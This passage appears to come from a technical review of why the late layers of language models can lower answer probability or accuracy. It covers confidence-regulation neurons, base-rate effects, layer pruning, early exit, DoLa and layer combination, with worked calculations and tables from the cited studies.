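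Both the attention heads and the MLP in the last layer contributed to the drop. Most of the heads gave most of their weight to the first token of the prompt. Some copied information from it, which raised the logits of common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. When Lv and colleagues made these heads attend only to the final position, the capital's probability halfway through the layer rose from 13.4% to 31.7%.

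To analyse the feed-forward network, they approximated its output $m$ as a weighted sum of the vectors available in that layer, plus a constant vector $b$:

$$m \approx b + \sum_h w_h a_h + w_r r$$

where $a_h$ is the output of attention head $h$ and $r$ is the residual-stream vector entering the layer. The constant is the same for every prompt in the task, so it can't carry information about a particular country. In GPT-2 Small, it pointed in almost the same direction as the average of all the tokens' unembedding vectors, weighted by how often each token occurs in text. The cosine similarity was 0.93, where 1 means the same direction. Subtracting $b$ raised the capital's final probability from 15.5% to 25.9%. In the unmodified model, it was 5.5%.

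Lv and colleagues call this an anti-overconfidence mechanism and describe it as universal. They also found a late fall in larger GPT-2 models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, and in a second task, naming the company that developed a product. In Llama-2-7B, however, the last layer's attention heads raised the correct answer's probability, and only the feed-forward network lowered it. Lv and colleagues tested the link with word frequency only in GPT-2 models, because they lacked frequency data for the others, and they call that part of the hypothesis anecdotal.

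The larger problem with using this result to explain a drop in accuracy is that Lv and colleagues measured probability. An answer can lose much of its probability and still rank first, in which case accuracy doesn't change. An earlier study by Merullo and colleagues tracked the correct answer's rank and found that it stays at the top in the last layers when the prompt contains one worked example. Lv and colleagues explain that this study missed the late fall in probability because it tracked rank.

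When the prompt contained no examples, GPT-2 Small often predicted words such as "not". This is reasonable, because a sentence in a real document could begin "The capital of France is not". It would count as an error only on a benchmark that considers every token rather than just the permitted answers.

Balogh found a similar effect in the same model. For 20 factual prompts, he estimated which neurons in the last feed-forward network (entries in its hidden layer, each with its own output vector) most influenced the answer, and set the top 20 to zero. The probability of the correct answer rose by 8.0 points on average, and it rose in 17 of the 20 prompts. Many of the influential neurons recurred from prompt to prompt, and their outputs favoured function words such as "the" and "in".

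Removing a different set of 20 neurons from that network made predictions on ordinary text worse, raising perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.1%. Balogh concludes that the network helps with common predictions at the expense of rare factual ones. The evidence for that trade-off is incomplete because he did not remove the same set of neurons in both tests. Each factual prompt also had its own set of 20, and on average only about seven of those were among the 27 neurons whose functions he describes.

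He grouped 204,800 tokens of ordinary text by how many of seven particular neurons were active. More active neurons roughly indicate a more predictable context. For the 206 tokens where none was active, the last feed-forward network raised the correct token's probability by 18.7 points on average. For the 77,950 tokens where all seven were active, it lowered that probability by 2.0 points. Averaged over all eight groups, the network lowered the correct token's probability by about one point.

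Pretraining can produce such a network because it doesn't maximise average probability. It minimises the average of

$$-\log P(\text{correct next token})$$

which penalises very low probabilities heavily. Raising a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 reduces this loss by 0.69, while lowering one from 0.80 to 0.78 increases it by only 0.025. One such improvement outweighs 27 such losses. A layer can therefore lower the probability of most correct tokens and still reduce the training loss.

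Accuracy can rise even when the average probability of the correct answer falls. This happened in the group with all seven neurons active, where the network changed 7,674 token predictions from wrong to correct and 3,530 from correct to wrong. A fall in the correct answer's probability, such as the one Lv and colleagues measured, is therefore weak evidence that accuracy fell.

### Lower confidence without a new answer

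*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons and token frequency neurons in the last feed-forward network. Both change the model's confidence, but they affect the ranking of tokens differently.

Entropy neurons work through the final normalisation. In GPT-2, this step is

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sigma(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

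where $m(x)$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\sigma(x)$ is essentially their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. GPT-2 Small has vectors of 768 numbers, but the unembedding matrix almost ignores about a dozen directions among them. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. When an entropy neuron is active, it makes the vector longer without directly changing any token's score. The normalisation then divides the whole vector by a larger number, so all the logits shrink together.

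Suppose the correct token has a logit of 3 and the only other token has a logit of 1. Softmax gives the correct token a probability of 0.88. If the normalisation halves both logits, to 1.5 and 0.5, the probability falls to 0.73, but the correct token still ranks first. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number never changes their order. This scaling can lower accuracy only if the model samples its answers, or if an answer has several tokens and the scaling differs between them.

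GPT-2's normalisation adds $\beta$ after the division, which gives each token's logit a constant part that does not shrink when the rest is scaled down, so the scaling can change the order of the tokens. If the scaled part puts the correct token 1.5 ahead of another token and the constant part puts it 1.0 behind, the correct token leads by 0.5. Halving the scaled part changes this to 0.75 − 1.0 = −0.25, so the other token has the higher logit. Llama models use a form of normalisation without $\beta$, so the order stays the same.

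In practice, the top prediction rarely changes. Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activity of each last-layer neuron in Llama 2 7B with its average. For some neurons, called entropy neurons, this changed the entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability) but had little effect on the top token. They also found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma models. In GPT-2, Llama 2 and Phi-2, about 80% of these neurons' effect passed through the normalisation, but in Pythia and Gemma only about 40% did. The remaining effect could change how the tokens are ranked.

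*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) later tested this mechanism using versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned to work without normalisation. In the original GPT-2 Medium, removing the three strongest confidence neurons reduced entropy by over 3% and changed the prediction loss by only 0.1%. In the version without normalisation, removing them changed neither. This is good evidence that the neurons act through the normalisation, at least in GPT-2.

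Entropy neurons lower the model's confidence, which limits the loss when it is wrong. GPT-2 Small becomes very confident when a passage repeats, because it can copy what came next the first time. When Stolfo and colleagues limited the activity of one entropy neuron on repeated text, entropy fell by up to 70%. On other text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

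Researchers have not used the same criteria to find these neurons in every model. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons with unusually large output weights. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that these neurons have smaller weights than others in Llama-3-8B, so a search for large weights could miss them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used large weights to select entropy neurons and found mostly the same ones before and after post-training.

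Token frequency neurons can change the ranking. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency:

$$z'_v = z_v + \alpha\,(\log f_v - \overline{\log f})$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, $f_v$ is its frequency in the training text, $\overline{\log f}$ is the average log-frequency over the vocabulary, and $\alpha$ depends on how active the neuron is. If one token is 100 times as common as another and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the common token gains 0.46 on the rare one. That is enough to overturn a small lead.

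Stolfo and colleagues found these neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small. The neuron they examined most closely, in Pythia 410M, suppressed common tokens and promoted rare ones. They had expected a neuron that lowers confidence to do the opposite, because a model without any information about the context can do no better than predict tokens by their frequency. On average, though, the model gave common tokens more probability than their frequency justified, so moving its predictions closer to the true frequencies meant lowering the probability of those tokens.

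This is the opposite of the shift that Lv and colleagues describe in GPT-2. Late layers therefore contain components that could make a rare correct answer either less or more likely, and the net effect may differ between models. Stolfo and colleagues studied next-token prediction and left question answering and reasoning to future research, so their results don't show how these neurons affect benchmark accuracy.

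### A base rate that doesn't suit the benchmark

A token-specific shift can be correct for pretraining text and still lower accuracy on a benchmark. The following invented example shows how.

Suppose that only two tokens are possible, a rare one and a common one, and that the rare one is the answer to a question. The evidence in the prompt favours the answer by 0.4 in log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. In pretraining text, the common token occurs more often, which gives the answer a base rate of −1.0 on the same scale. The best prediction for pretraining text adds the two:

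$$0.4 + (-1.0) = -0.6, \qquad P(\text{answer}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.6}} \approx 0.35$$

The correct answer has a probability of 0.35, which is lower than the common token's. If an intermediate layer already contains the evidence and a late layer adds the base rate, the lens prediction will change from correct to wrong.

With this amount of evidence, the rare token comes next only 35% of the time in pretraining text, so choosing the common one is right. On a benchmark where each token is the correct answer equally often overall, the rare token is correct 60% of the time given the same evidence.

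| Prediction | Chosen token | Right in pretraining text | Right on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | Rare | 35% | 60% |
| Evidence plus base rate | Common | 65% | 40% |

The late layer improves accuracy by 30 points in pretraining text and lowers it by 20 points on the benchmark. It changes the model's answer only when the evidence weakly favours the rare token. If the evidence favours the rare token by more than 1.0, the model still picks it, and if the evidence favours the common token, the base rate only adds to that token's lead. The overall drop therefore depends on how many questions leave the model with only weak evidence for the rare token.

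The example doesn't explain why a late layer would add the base rate, since the residual stream is a sum and any layer could add it. The final normalisation and the unembedding could also contain it, but then the lens would apply it at every layer and accuracy would not drop at the end. One might expect some of the adjustment in the last layer because the model can take nearly all the other evidence into account only there. In Balogh's comparison of GPT-2 Small's feed-forward networks, the group of neurons that pushes towards function words appeared only in the last network.

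Pretraining text includes exams, so a good predictor would also adjust its base rates when the prompt looks like an exam. The final layers should therefore lower accuracy most when the prompt doesn't make clear what sort of text comes next.

### Specialising in the next token

The remaining explanation is that late layers keep the information needed to predict the next token and discard wider meaning. *Layer-Aware Embedding Fusion for LLMs in Text Classifications* (Gwak and Jung, 2025) uses this to explain why classifiers trained on the last layer did worse than those trained on earlier ones. It argues that the last layer focuses on syntax and position, while classification needs a broader understanding of the text.

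The paper doesn't test this explanation, and the drops it reports are small. It trained classifiers on vectors from five language models, using two sets of film reviews and two sets of news articles. On the smaller news set, Llama 2's accuracy was 97.9% at layer 28 and 97.1% at the last layer, a difference of 18 articles out of 2,189. One of the largest drops was in Qwen2.5, which fell from 94.8% to 93.4% on film reviews, a difference of 13 reviews out of 872. In 4 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the paper lists no earlier layer that did better than the last. It also compares the last layer with whichever layer scored highest, which exaggerates the drops. The text gives an average difference of about four points (0.04), but no gap in the tables is that large.

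He and Su provide more direct evidence that late layers discard information. They tested how well each layer's vectors predict the current and previous tokens, as well as the next one. Predictions of the current and previous tokens got worse with depth, while predictions of future tokens improved. But they used the same measure based on token numbers, and a vector could lose the exact previous word while still representing what the passage means.

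*Rep2Text* (2025) tests how much of a text can be recovered from a single vector. It uses a separate decoder for each of six layers of Llama-3.1-8B to reconstruct 16-token Wikipedia passages from only the last token's vector. Recovery was best around layers 10 to 15 of the 32. The reconstructions best matched the original sentence structure and meaning near layer 10, and the names of people and places at layer 15. The topic was recovered about equally well from layer 10 to layer 20.

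These results fit the idea that later layers lose detail, but the loss begins near the middle of the model, so its cause can't be confined to the last few layers. Losing the wording of a question may also do no harm once the model has computed the answer.

Evidence from comparisons across languages is more mixed. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) measures how well one model's vectors for English sentences predict another model's vectors for their translations, and the reverse. Wording differs between languages, so a good match suggests shared meaning. With English sentences in Llama 3 8B and Hungarian ones in DeepSeek-V3, central layers matched best, but the match did not simply decline from there to the output, because the last layer was more informative than layers before it. This result would be hard to explain if late layers steadily discarded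 meaning.

Researchers also disagree about which layers are richest in meaning. *NITP* (2026) places them among the shallow layers and proposes a pretraining method that trains the deep layers to preserve what the shallow ones contain. Skean and colleagues found the best text embeddings near the middle, and Gwak and Jung favour middle-to-late layers. These studies measure different things, so they may all be right, but together they don't identify where the model starts to lose the meaning that a benchmark needs.

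Specialising in next-token prediction also does not easily explain a drop in lens accuracy, because it should help when the next token is the answer. It better explains the drops seen with embeddings and probes. But a probe's accuracy can fall because the information has become harder for it to extract, even if the layers have not removed it.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations make different predictions about when the correct answer should lose its lead in the late layers:

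| Explanation | Prompt format | Frequency of the answer | Number of correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards common tokens | Larger drop when other continuations are plausible | Larger drop for rare answers | Smaller drop with more examples |
| Uniform rescaling | No change in the top answer | No change in the top answer | No change in the top answer |
| Specialisation in the next token | Smaller drop when the answer comes next | No clear prediction | Smaller drop if the examples show that the answer comes next |

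Lv and colleagues varied the prompt format and the number of examples. When they changed "the capital of France is" to "France's capital is", GPT-2 Small predicted the type of the next word with less certainty. At layer 9, "located" was the top prediction for almost every prompt, and the probability of the country's name was about 5%, compared with up to 50% for the original wording. Adding examples removed the difference between the two formats. With examples, the last layer still lowered the capital's probability, but by less.

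Both results are consistent with the shift mattering most when the prompt is ambiguous. They are also consistent with specialisation, because the examples show the model that a capital should come next. Lv and colleagues reported probabilities, so neither result shows how many answers changed.

In Halawi and colleagues' experiments, examples with wrong labels caused accuracy to fall in the late layers. A drop that grows as wrong examples are added suggests that the model is copying from the prompt. A base-rate shift is more consistent with a drop that shrinks as correct examples are added.

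Multiple-choice results are compatible with a shift towards common words but don't confirm it. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal compared only the four option letters, so a shift towards "the" or "not" could not affect their scores. Accuracy usually rose after the decision layer, but it might have risen without such a shift too. Their models were also instruction-tuned, which may have affected the results. In Lv and colleagues' tests, the final probability of the correct capital was 29.1% in the base version of Llama-2-7B and 76.6% in the chat version, although the last feed-forward network lowered that probability in both.

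None of these studies compared the late drop for rare and common answers. Ruscio and Thompson came closest, finding that a preference for common tokens explained few of the failures on their factual questions.

A direct test would use questions with the same two possible answers, one common and one rare, each correct half of the time. If late layers add a base rate from pretraining, they should lower accuracy when the rare answer is correct and raise it by less when the common answer is correct. Uniform rescaling would not change accuracy in either case.

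## What happens if the late layers are removed or bypassed?

Deleting late layers usually lowers a model's multiple-choice scores or leaves them about level, and it does much more damage when the model has to write out its reasoning. If late layers spoiled more answers than they corrected, deleting them should raise scores. A few scores do rise, but the clearest rise, on a test of truthfulness, probably comes from the model losing knowledge.

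### Deleting blocks of layers

Two studies from 2024 showed that models can lose many of their later layers and still do well on multiple-choice exams. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the block of $n$ layers that changes the residual stream least. They took the vector at the last token before and after each block and measured the angle between the two:

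$$d(h_\ell, h_{\ell+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+n}\rVert}\right)$$

The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for perpendicular ones. They deleted the block with the smallest distance and joined the layers on either side of it. They then repaired some of the damage by briefly fine-tuning the model on web text, which took little compute. They call this step healing.

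Distances were usually smallest among the deeper layers. But blocks that included the last layer had some of the largest distances, so Gromov and colleagues advise against removing that layer.

After healing, MMLU accuracy stayed roughly flat until 45% to 55% of the layers were removed in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Accuracy then fell abruptly to chance. Loss on ordinary text, by contrast, rose steadily with every layer removed. The flat stretch in accuracy suggests that the removed layers did little for MMLU. If they had been making answers worse, removing them would have raised accuracy.

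Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored each layer separately by how much it turns the vectors that pass through it:

$$\text{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+1}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+1}\rVert}\right]$$

where the average runs over the tokens of a sample of text. They deleted the lowest-scoring layers, which made up about a quarter of each model. The table gives scores before and after. XSum asks for a short summary of a news article, while the other two tests have fixed answers.

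| Model | MMLU | BoolQ | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.4 → 44.0 | 71.6 → 74.7 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.0 → 54.7 | 82.4 → 62.5 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 53.9 → 45.8 | 74.1 → 67.8 | 20.8 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 59.5 → 52.1 | 77.9 → 62.5 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

Llama 2 7B gained 3 points on BoolQ's yes/no questions, but the other three models lost between 6 and 20 points. The gain is therefore poor evidence that late layers generally make yes/no answers worse. Both smaller models almost completely lost the ability to summarize, even though Llama 2 7B kept nearly all of its MMLU score.

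Men and colleagues also deleted only the last layer of Llama 2 7B, or one of its two parts, and measured perplexity on 100 samples from books:

| Removed from the last layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Attention | 7.65 |
| Feed-forward network | 12.35 |
| Both | 13.37 |

Almost all of the damage came from losing the feed-forward network. Men and colleagues suggest that this network acts as part of the final step that turns vectors into token scores. In Lv and colleagues' experiments on the same model, it lowered the probability of correct capital cities, but it clearly improves predictions on text as a whole.

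### Scoring by likelihood or by generation

The contrast between MMLU and XSum reflects two ways of scoring a model. In likelihood scoring, the model's choice is the listed answer it gives the highest probability. In generation scoring, the model writes text, and a program looks for the answer in it.

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested each altered model on MMLU with both likelihood and generation scoring. Under two versions of likelihood scoring, accuracy fell mainly when they removed one of the first few layers. Under generation scoring, it also fell substantially when they removed middle or deep layers. They conclude that likelihood tests greatly underestimate how fragile a pruned model is.

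The two methods can disagree even on a single token, as in the earlier example where a new line outranked the option letters. A pruned model may still rank the right letter above the others but begin its reply with another word and never give a letter.

Errors can also compound in longer answers, as *LayerSkip* also pointed out. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens and each has an independent 1% chance of ruining it. Only about 13% of solutions would avoid a ruinous error ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$), compared with 82% if the chance were 0.1%. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect.

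A lower score under generation scoring could mean that the model has lost an ability or that it can no longer write properly. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by deleting single layers from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models and measuring how repetitive the resulting text was. Without layer 24, Mistral gave valid answers and then rambled, so its text got much worse while its task scores held up. In Qwen and Llama, the text stayed largely intact when the deleted layer was near those whose removal hurt mathematics and coding most.

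Another test used 200 short arithmetic problems, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and compared only the probabilities of the ten digits as the next token. Removing layers near the middle still lowered Llama's accuracy substantially. Because the test didn't require the model to write anything, the model must have lost some of its ability to calculate. Likelihood scoring can therefore detect damage from pruning when the task depends on what the missing layers do.

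Results from Gromov and colleagues also show that the scoring method isn't the whole explanation. They tested pruned versions of Llama 2 70B on a form of MMLU in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Accuracy stayed flat over a wide range of pruning, as it had on ordinary MMLU. However, the unpruned model scored only about 43% this way, compared with 69% when it answered directly. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses among sentence endings by likelihood, accuracy began to fall with even slight pruning.

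Removing layers may hurt HellaSwag accuracy more than MMLU accuracy because HellaSwag's answers are longer. An MMLU answer is usually one letter, while a HellaSwag ending has many tokens, and the model must predict all of them fairly well to give the right ending a high score. Song and colleagues found that deleting middle or later layers from Llama-3.1-8B barely affected HellaSwag accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. But they measured the effect layer by layer, whereas Gromov and colleagues removed whole blocks. With so many layers tested, a few small gains are likely to occur by chance.

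Further training restores multiple-choice scores more easily than written reasoning. Shrestha and colleagues deleted a quarter of the layers from several models, then fine-tuned each one on responses from its unpruned version. Llama kept nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tests that required written answers. Training a pruned Llama on GSM8K problems raised its score on new problems from 0.9% to 51.5%, but the unpruned model scored 79.3%.

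### A gain on TruthfulQA

Tyukin, Dovonon and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It*, removed the last layers of two pretrained Llama 2 models without further training. One score went up, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as myths about health.

| Model | Layers kept | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
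| 7B | 100% | 46.6 | 38.8 | 53.1 | 78.6 |
| 7B | 90% | 46.4 | 39.6 | 47.7 | 69.3 |
| 7B | 75% | 45.9 | 45.1 | 38.3 | 53.0 |
| 7B | 66% | 40.3 | 46.2 | 35.2 | 46.8 |
| 13B | 100% | 55.4 | 36.9 | 59.6 | 82.1 |
| 13B | 90% | 54.8 | 37.1 | 51.3 | 71.3 |
| 13B | 75% | 53.2 | 42.5 | 40.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B | 66% | 51.8 | 45.3 | 37.8 | 46.8 |

Removing every layer above a certain point is equivalent to taking a logit-lens reading at that point, so the table also covers some of the depths missing from *LayerSkip*, which measured Llama models only at the middle and last layers. On MMLU, both models improved with each increase in measured depth, up to the full model. The last quarter of the layers added only 0.7 points to the 7B model and 2.2 points to the 13B model. There could still be a small peak between the measured depths.

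Without the last third of their layers, the 7B model gained 7.4 points on TruthfulQA and the 13B model gained 8.4. Tyukin and colleagues infer that shrinking a trained model can make it more truthful. The gains would fit the idea that late layers replace true answers with popular false ones.

A simpler possible explanation is the way TruthfulQA is usually scored. On the public leaderboard whose tests Tyukin and colleagues used, the score was the share of probability that a model gives to the true statements in a list of true and false ones. Suppose a question has three true statements and four false ones. A model that has learned the popular myth might give the true statements only 30% of the probability. A model that has learned nothing about the subject and gives all seven statements equal probability would score 3/7, or 43%. Deleting layers could move a model from the first state towards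 the second, raising its score by up to 13 points without it having learned or recovered anything.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they removed a similar number of layers but kept the very last one, the 13B model scored 46.9 on TruthfulQA, its highest result, but only 19.1 on MMLU, where guessing would give 25. Since the model did worse than guessing on a general exam, its higher TruthfulQA score is unlikely to mean that it had become better informed about myths. The 7B model also scored 46.9 on TruthfulQA, although the two full models had different scores.

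These figures may be wrong. In every pruned row, the TruthfulQA, ARC and HellaSwag scores are identical to those in the table for another experiment, which removed only feed-forward networks, so at least one table probably contains a copying error. In the other table, the 13B model's MMLU score is 20.4, which is also below chance, so the argument holds with either set of scores.

The 7B model with 75% of its layers is harder to explain. It gained 6.3 points on TruthfulQA and lost only 0.7 on MMLU, so its knowledge seemed intact. But TruthfulQA compares whole statements, so HellaSwag is a better comparison than MMLU, and the model lost 25.6 points on HellaSwag. The gain in TruthfulQA score is probably real, but it doesn't show that the late layers were hiding true answers. Testing the pruned model on the same statements without the questions would help settle this. If it scored about as well,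 it would not be using the questions to tell true from false.

The experiment that kept the last layer also shows that accuracy can fall sharply when the remaining layers receive vectors unlike those they were trained on. The 13B model scored 51.8 on MMLU without its last third, but 19.1 when the last layer was kept and the rest of that third was removed.

### Stopping early

Early exit leaves the model intact but lets it answer before the last layer. After each of several layers, a classifier or the model's own unembedding produces an answer and a measure of confidence, such as the probability of the top option. If the confidence passes a threshold, the model stops and returns that answer. Otherwise it continues to the next layer. Easy questions should therefore use fewer layers than hard ones.

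Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) used this method in *Shallow-Deep Networks* to study what they call overthinking, which occurs when a network reaches the right answer before its last layer. It wastes computation if the answer stays right and is destructive if the answer becomes wrong. Earlier work had used the word differently, to describe networks as a whole.

The experiments used image classifiers, not language models. In one experiment, six small classifiers were attached at different depths of VGG-16, a network that sorts pictures from the Tiny ImageNet benchmark into 200 categories. Only these additions were trained, so the original network's predictions stayed the same.

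| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full network | 58.6 |
| Best single earlier classifier | 59.3 |
| Best result with confidence-based exits | 60.4 |
| Correct if any classifier or the full network is right | 75 |

The last row, which Kaya and colleagues call cumulative accuracy, assumes an oracle that always picks the right classifier. It suggests that overthinking lowers the network's accuracy by 16 points. The practical method recovered less than two of those points. The network's average confidence was about 0.3 for the correct internal answers it later changed, compared with 0.6 for its other correct internal answers, so a rule that stops when confidence is high will miss most of these cases.

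Early exits helped much more when someone had tampered with the network. Kaya and colleagues trained a version of VGG-16 that labelled any picture with a small white square in the corner as a dog. On such pictures, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the sixth 38% and the full network 12%. Stopping early raised accuracy to 84%. The late layers in this network overrode correct answers, much as they did in GPT-J when the examples in the prompt had wrong labels.

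The oracle figure is tempting for language models too, but it rises with the number of layers, even if none of them knows anything. If ten layers each guess independently among four options, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{10} \approx 0.94$$

The last of the ten guesses scores 25%, so by this calculation the model would lose 69 points to "overthinking". Restricting the calculation to questions that the last layer gets wrong doesn't help, since at least one of the nine earlier guesses would be right on 92% of them. Real layers are far from independent, which makes the inflation smaller, but any change in the prediction between layers still gives the oracle another chance to be right.

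Luck inflates Kaya and colleagues' figure less, because seven random guesses among 200 categories would include the right one only about 3% of the time. But their classifiers don't guess at random. If a network has narrowed a picture down to two similar dog breeds and its classifiers are split between them, the oracle will often be correct.

One control is to count how often each wrong option leads at some earlier layer. When the model gets a four-option question wrong, two wrong options remain besides the one it chose. If the correct option led earlier no more often than either of these, the earlier layers held no extra information about the answer. A fairer test uses a method that must decide when to stop without seeing the answer. Wei and colleagues' early-exit rule, which works this way, did not beat full depth on any of the six language models they tried.

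### Subtracting an earlier layer

DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) is a 2023 method by Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues. It instead treats an earlier layer as a less informed version of the model and favours tokens that gain probability between that layer and the final one.

To choose each token, DoLa first applies the unembedding to the last layer and to a set $J$ of earlier layers, which gives the distributions $p_L$ and $p_j$. It then selects the earlier layer whose distribution differs most from the last:

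$$M = \arg\max_{j \in J}\ \text{JSD}(p_L \,\|\, p_j)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a symmetrical relative of KL divergence. Finally, it scores each token $v$ by

$$F(v) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{p_L(v)}{p_M(v)} & \text{if } p_L(v) \ge \alpha \max_w p_L(w) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and applies softmax to the scores. The condition, usually with $\alpha = 0.1$, excludes tokens that the last layer considers very unlikely. Without it, a nonsense token that rose from one in a billion to one in a million would win easily.

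The table shows two invented cases. The second uses the earlier question about the hottest planet, with layer 26 as the contrasting layer. In both cases, no other token passes the cutoff.

| Question | Token | Earlier layer | Last layer | Ratio | After DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra (correct) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 0.91 |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
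| Hottest planet | Venus (correct) | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Hottest planet | Mercury | 0.11 | 0.59 | 5.4 | 0.92 |

DoLa corrects the first answer because the late layers were raising the probability of Canberra, but not by enough. It makes the second answer worse because the late layers were lowering the probability of Venus. If DoLa improves a model's answers, that is evidence that the late layers mostly add correct information, not that earlier layers are more accurate.

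The cutoff also limits which errors DoLa can correct. If the last layer gives a wrong token a probability above about 0.91, every other token has less than a tenth of that probability, so DoLa can't choose any of them.

### Combining layers

Other methods use many layers at once. Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026), in *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, averaged each layer's vectors over all the tokens of a text to get one vector per layer. They then trained a small network to combine these vectors, keeping the language model fixed.

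Their network treats the layers as points in a graph. Each point repeatedly receives information from the points it is connected to, and the network then pools the results into a single vector for the whole text. The connections follow a Cayley graph, a regular pattern from group theory in which every point has four connections and can reach any other in a few steps. These graphs come only in certain sizes, with

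$$|V_n| = n^3 \prod_{p\,\mid\,n}\left(1 - \frac{1}{p^2}\right)$$

points, where $p$ runs over the prime factors of $n$. Llama 3 8B supplies 33 vectors, one for the input and one for each of its 32 layers. The smallest graph that can hold them has $n = 4$ and 48 points, so 15 points start out empty.

The method performed much better than the last layer's vector, but most of the improvement doesn't come from the earlier layers. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 8B on three tests: sorting bank customers' requests into 77 types, recognising emotions, and judging the mood of lines of poetry.

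| Input and method | Bank requests | Emotions | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 68.3 | 34.2 | 41.0 |
| Best single layer | 71.9 | 38.4 | 47.0 |
| Last layer with a small trained network | 86.7 | 67.7 | 75.0 |
| All layers with the Cayley graph | 92.9 | 73.4 | 79.0 |

On bank requests, a small trained network using only the last layer achieved 18 of the 25 points gained. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the last layer, in a form that the simpler method didn't extract. The other layers may account for the remaining 4 to 6 points on each test, though the two trained networks also differ in design and each figure comes from a single run. All three tests involve classifying short texts, so they show little about whether combining layers would help a model answer exam questions.

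Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, combined layers to improve a model's confidence in different languages. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. They measured this with expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

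where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total.

Zhou and colleagues kept the last layer's answer and measured how much probability each earlier layer gave it. On English multiple-choice questions, calibration was best at the last layer. In most other languages, it was best slightly earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3, then worsened. For each language, they used a separate set of questions to find the layers that were better calibrated than the last one, then averaged those layers' probabilities. On a translated version of MMLU, this reduced LLaMA3's calibration error from 22.4% to 6.0%.

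Accuracy stayed at 43.2% because the method never changes an answer. The result shows that the quality of the model's confidence falls in the late layers, which can happen even if accuracy rises all the way to the last layer. Before the correction, LLaMA3 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 36.0%. This fits the earlier evidence that the last layers can lower confidence without changing the answer.

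Zhou and colleagues suggest that training centred on English adapts the last layer to English and makes it less suited to other languages. They point out that the models with the most English-centred post-training have the largest gaps in calibration between English and other languages. But the eight model families they compare also differ in how many languages their pretraining covered, so the gaps could come from either stage.

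## Does supervised fine-tuning mainly change the last layers?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually changes a model's activations and weights most near the output. But when researchers train or reset one group of layers at a time, the last layers rarely matter most for the improvement in scores.

The claim that supervised fine-tuning mainly changes the last layers can refer to weights, activations, or the changes that improve performance. If someone fine-tunes only the first layer of a 32-layer model, all the weight changes and the source of any improvement are in that layer, but the activations will change in every layer and may change most in the last.

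### Activations differ most near the output

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave both versions the same texts, averaged each layer's vectors over the tokens of each text, and compared the two sets of averages using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score between two sets of activations.

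CKA depends on how each version arranges the texts relative to one another. Let $H$ be a matrix with one row per text, containing that text's average vector at a given layer. The matrix $K = HH^\top$ then has an entry for every pair of texts, which is large when their vectors are long and point in similar directions. After centring, which removes the effect of the average over all texts, the score is

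$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} b_{ij}\,s_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} b_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}^2}}$$

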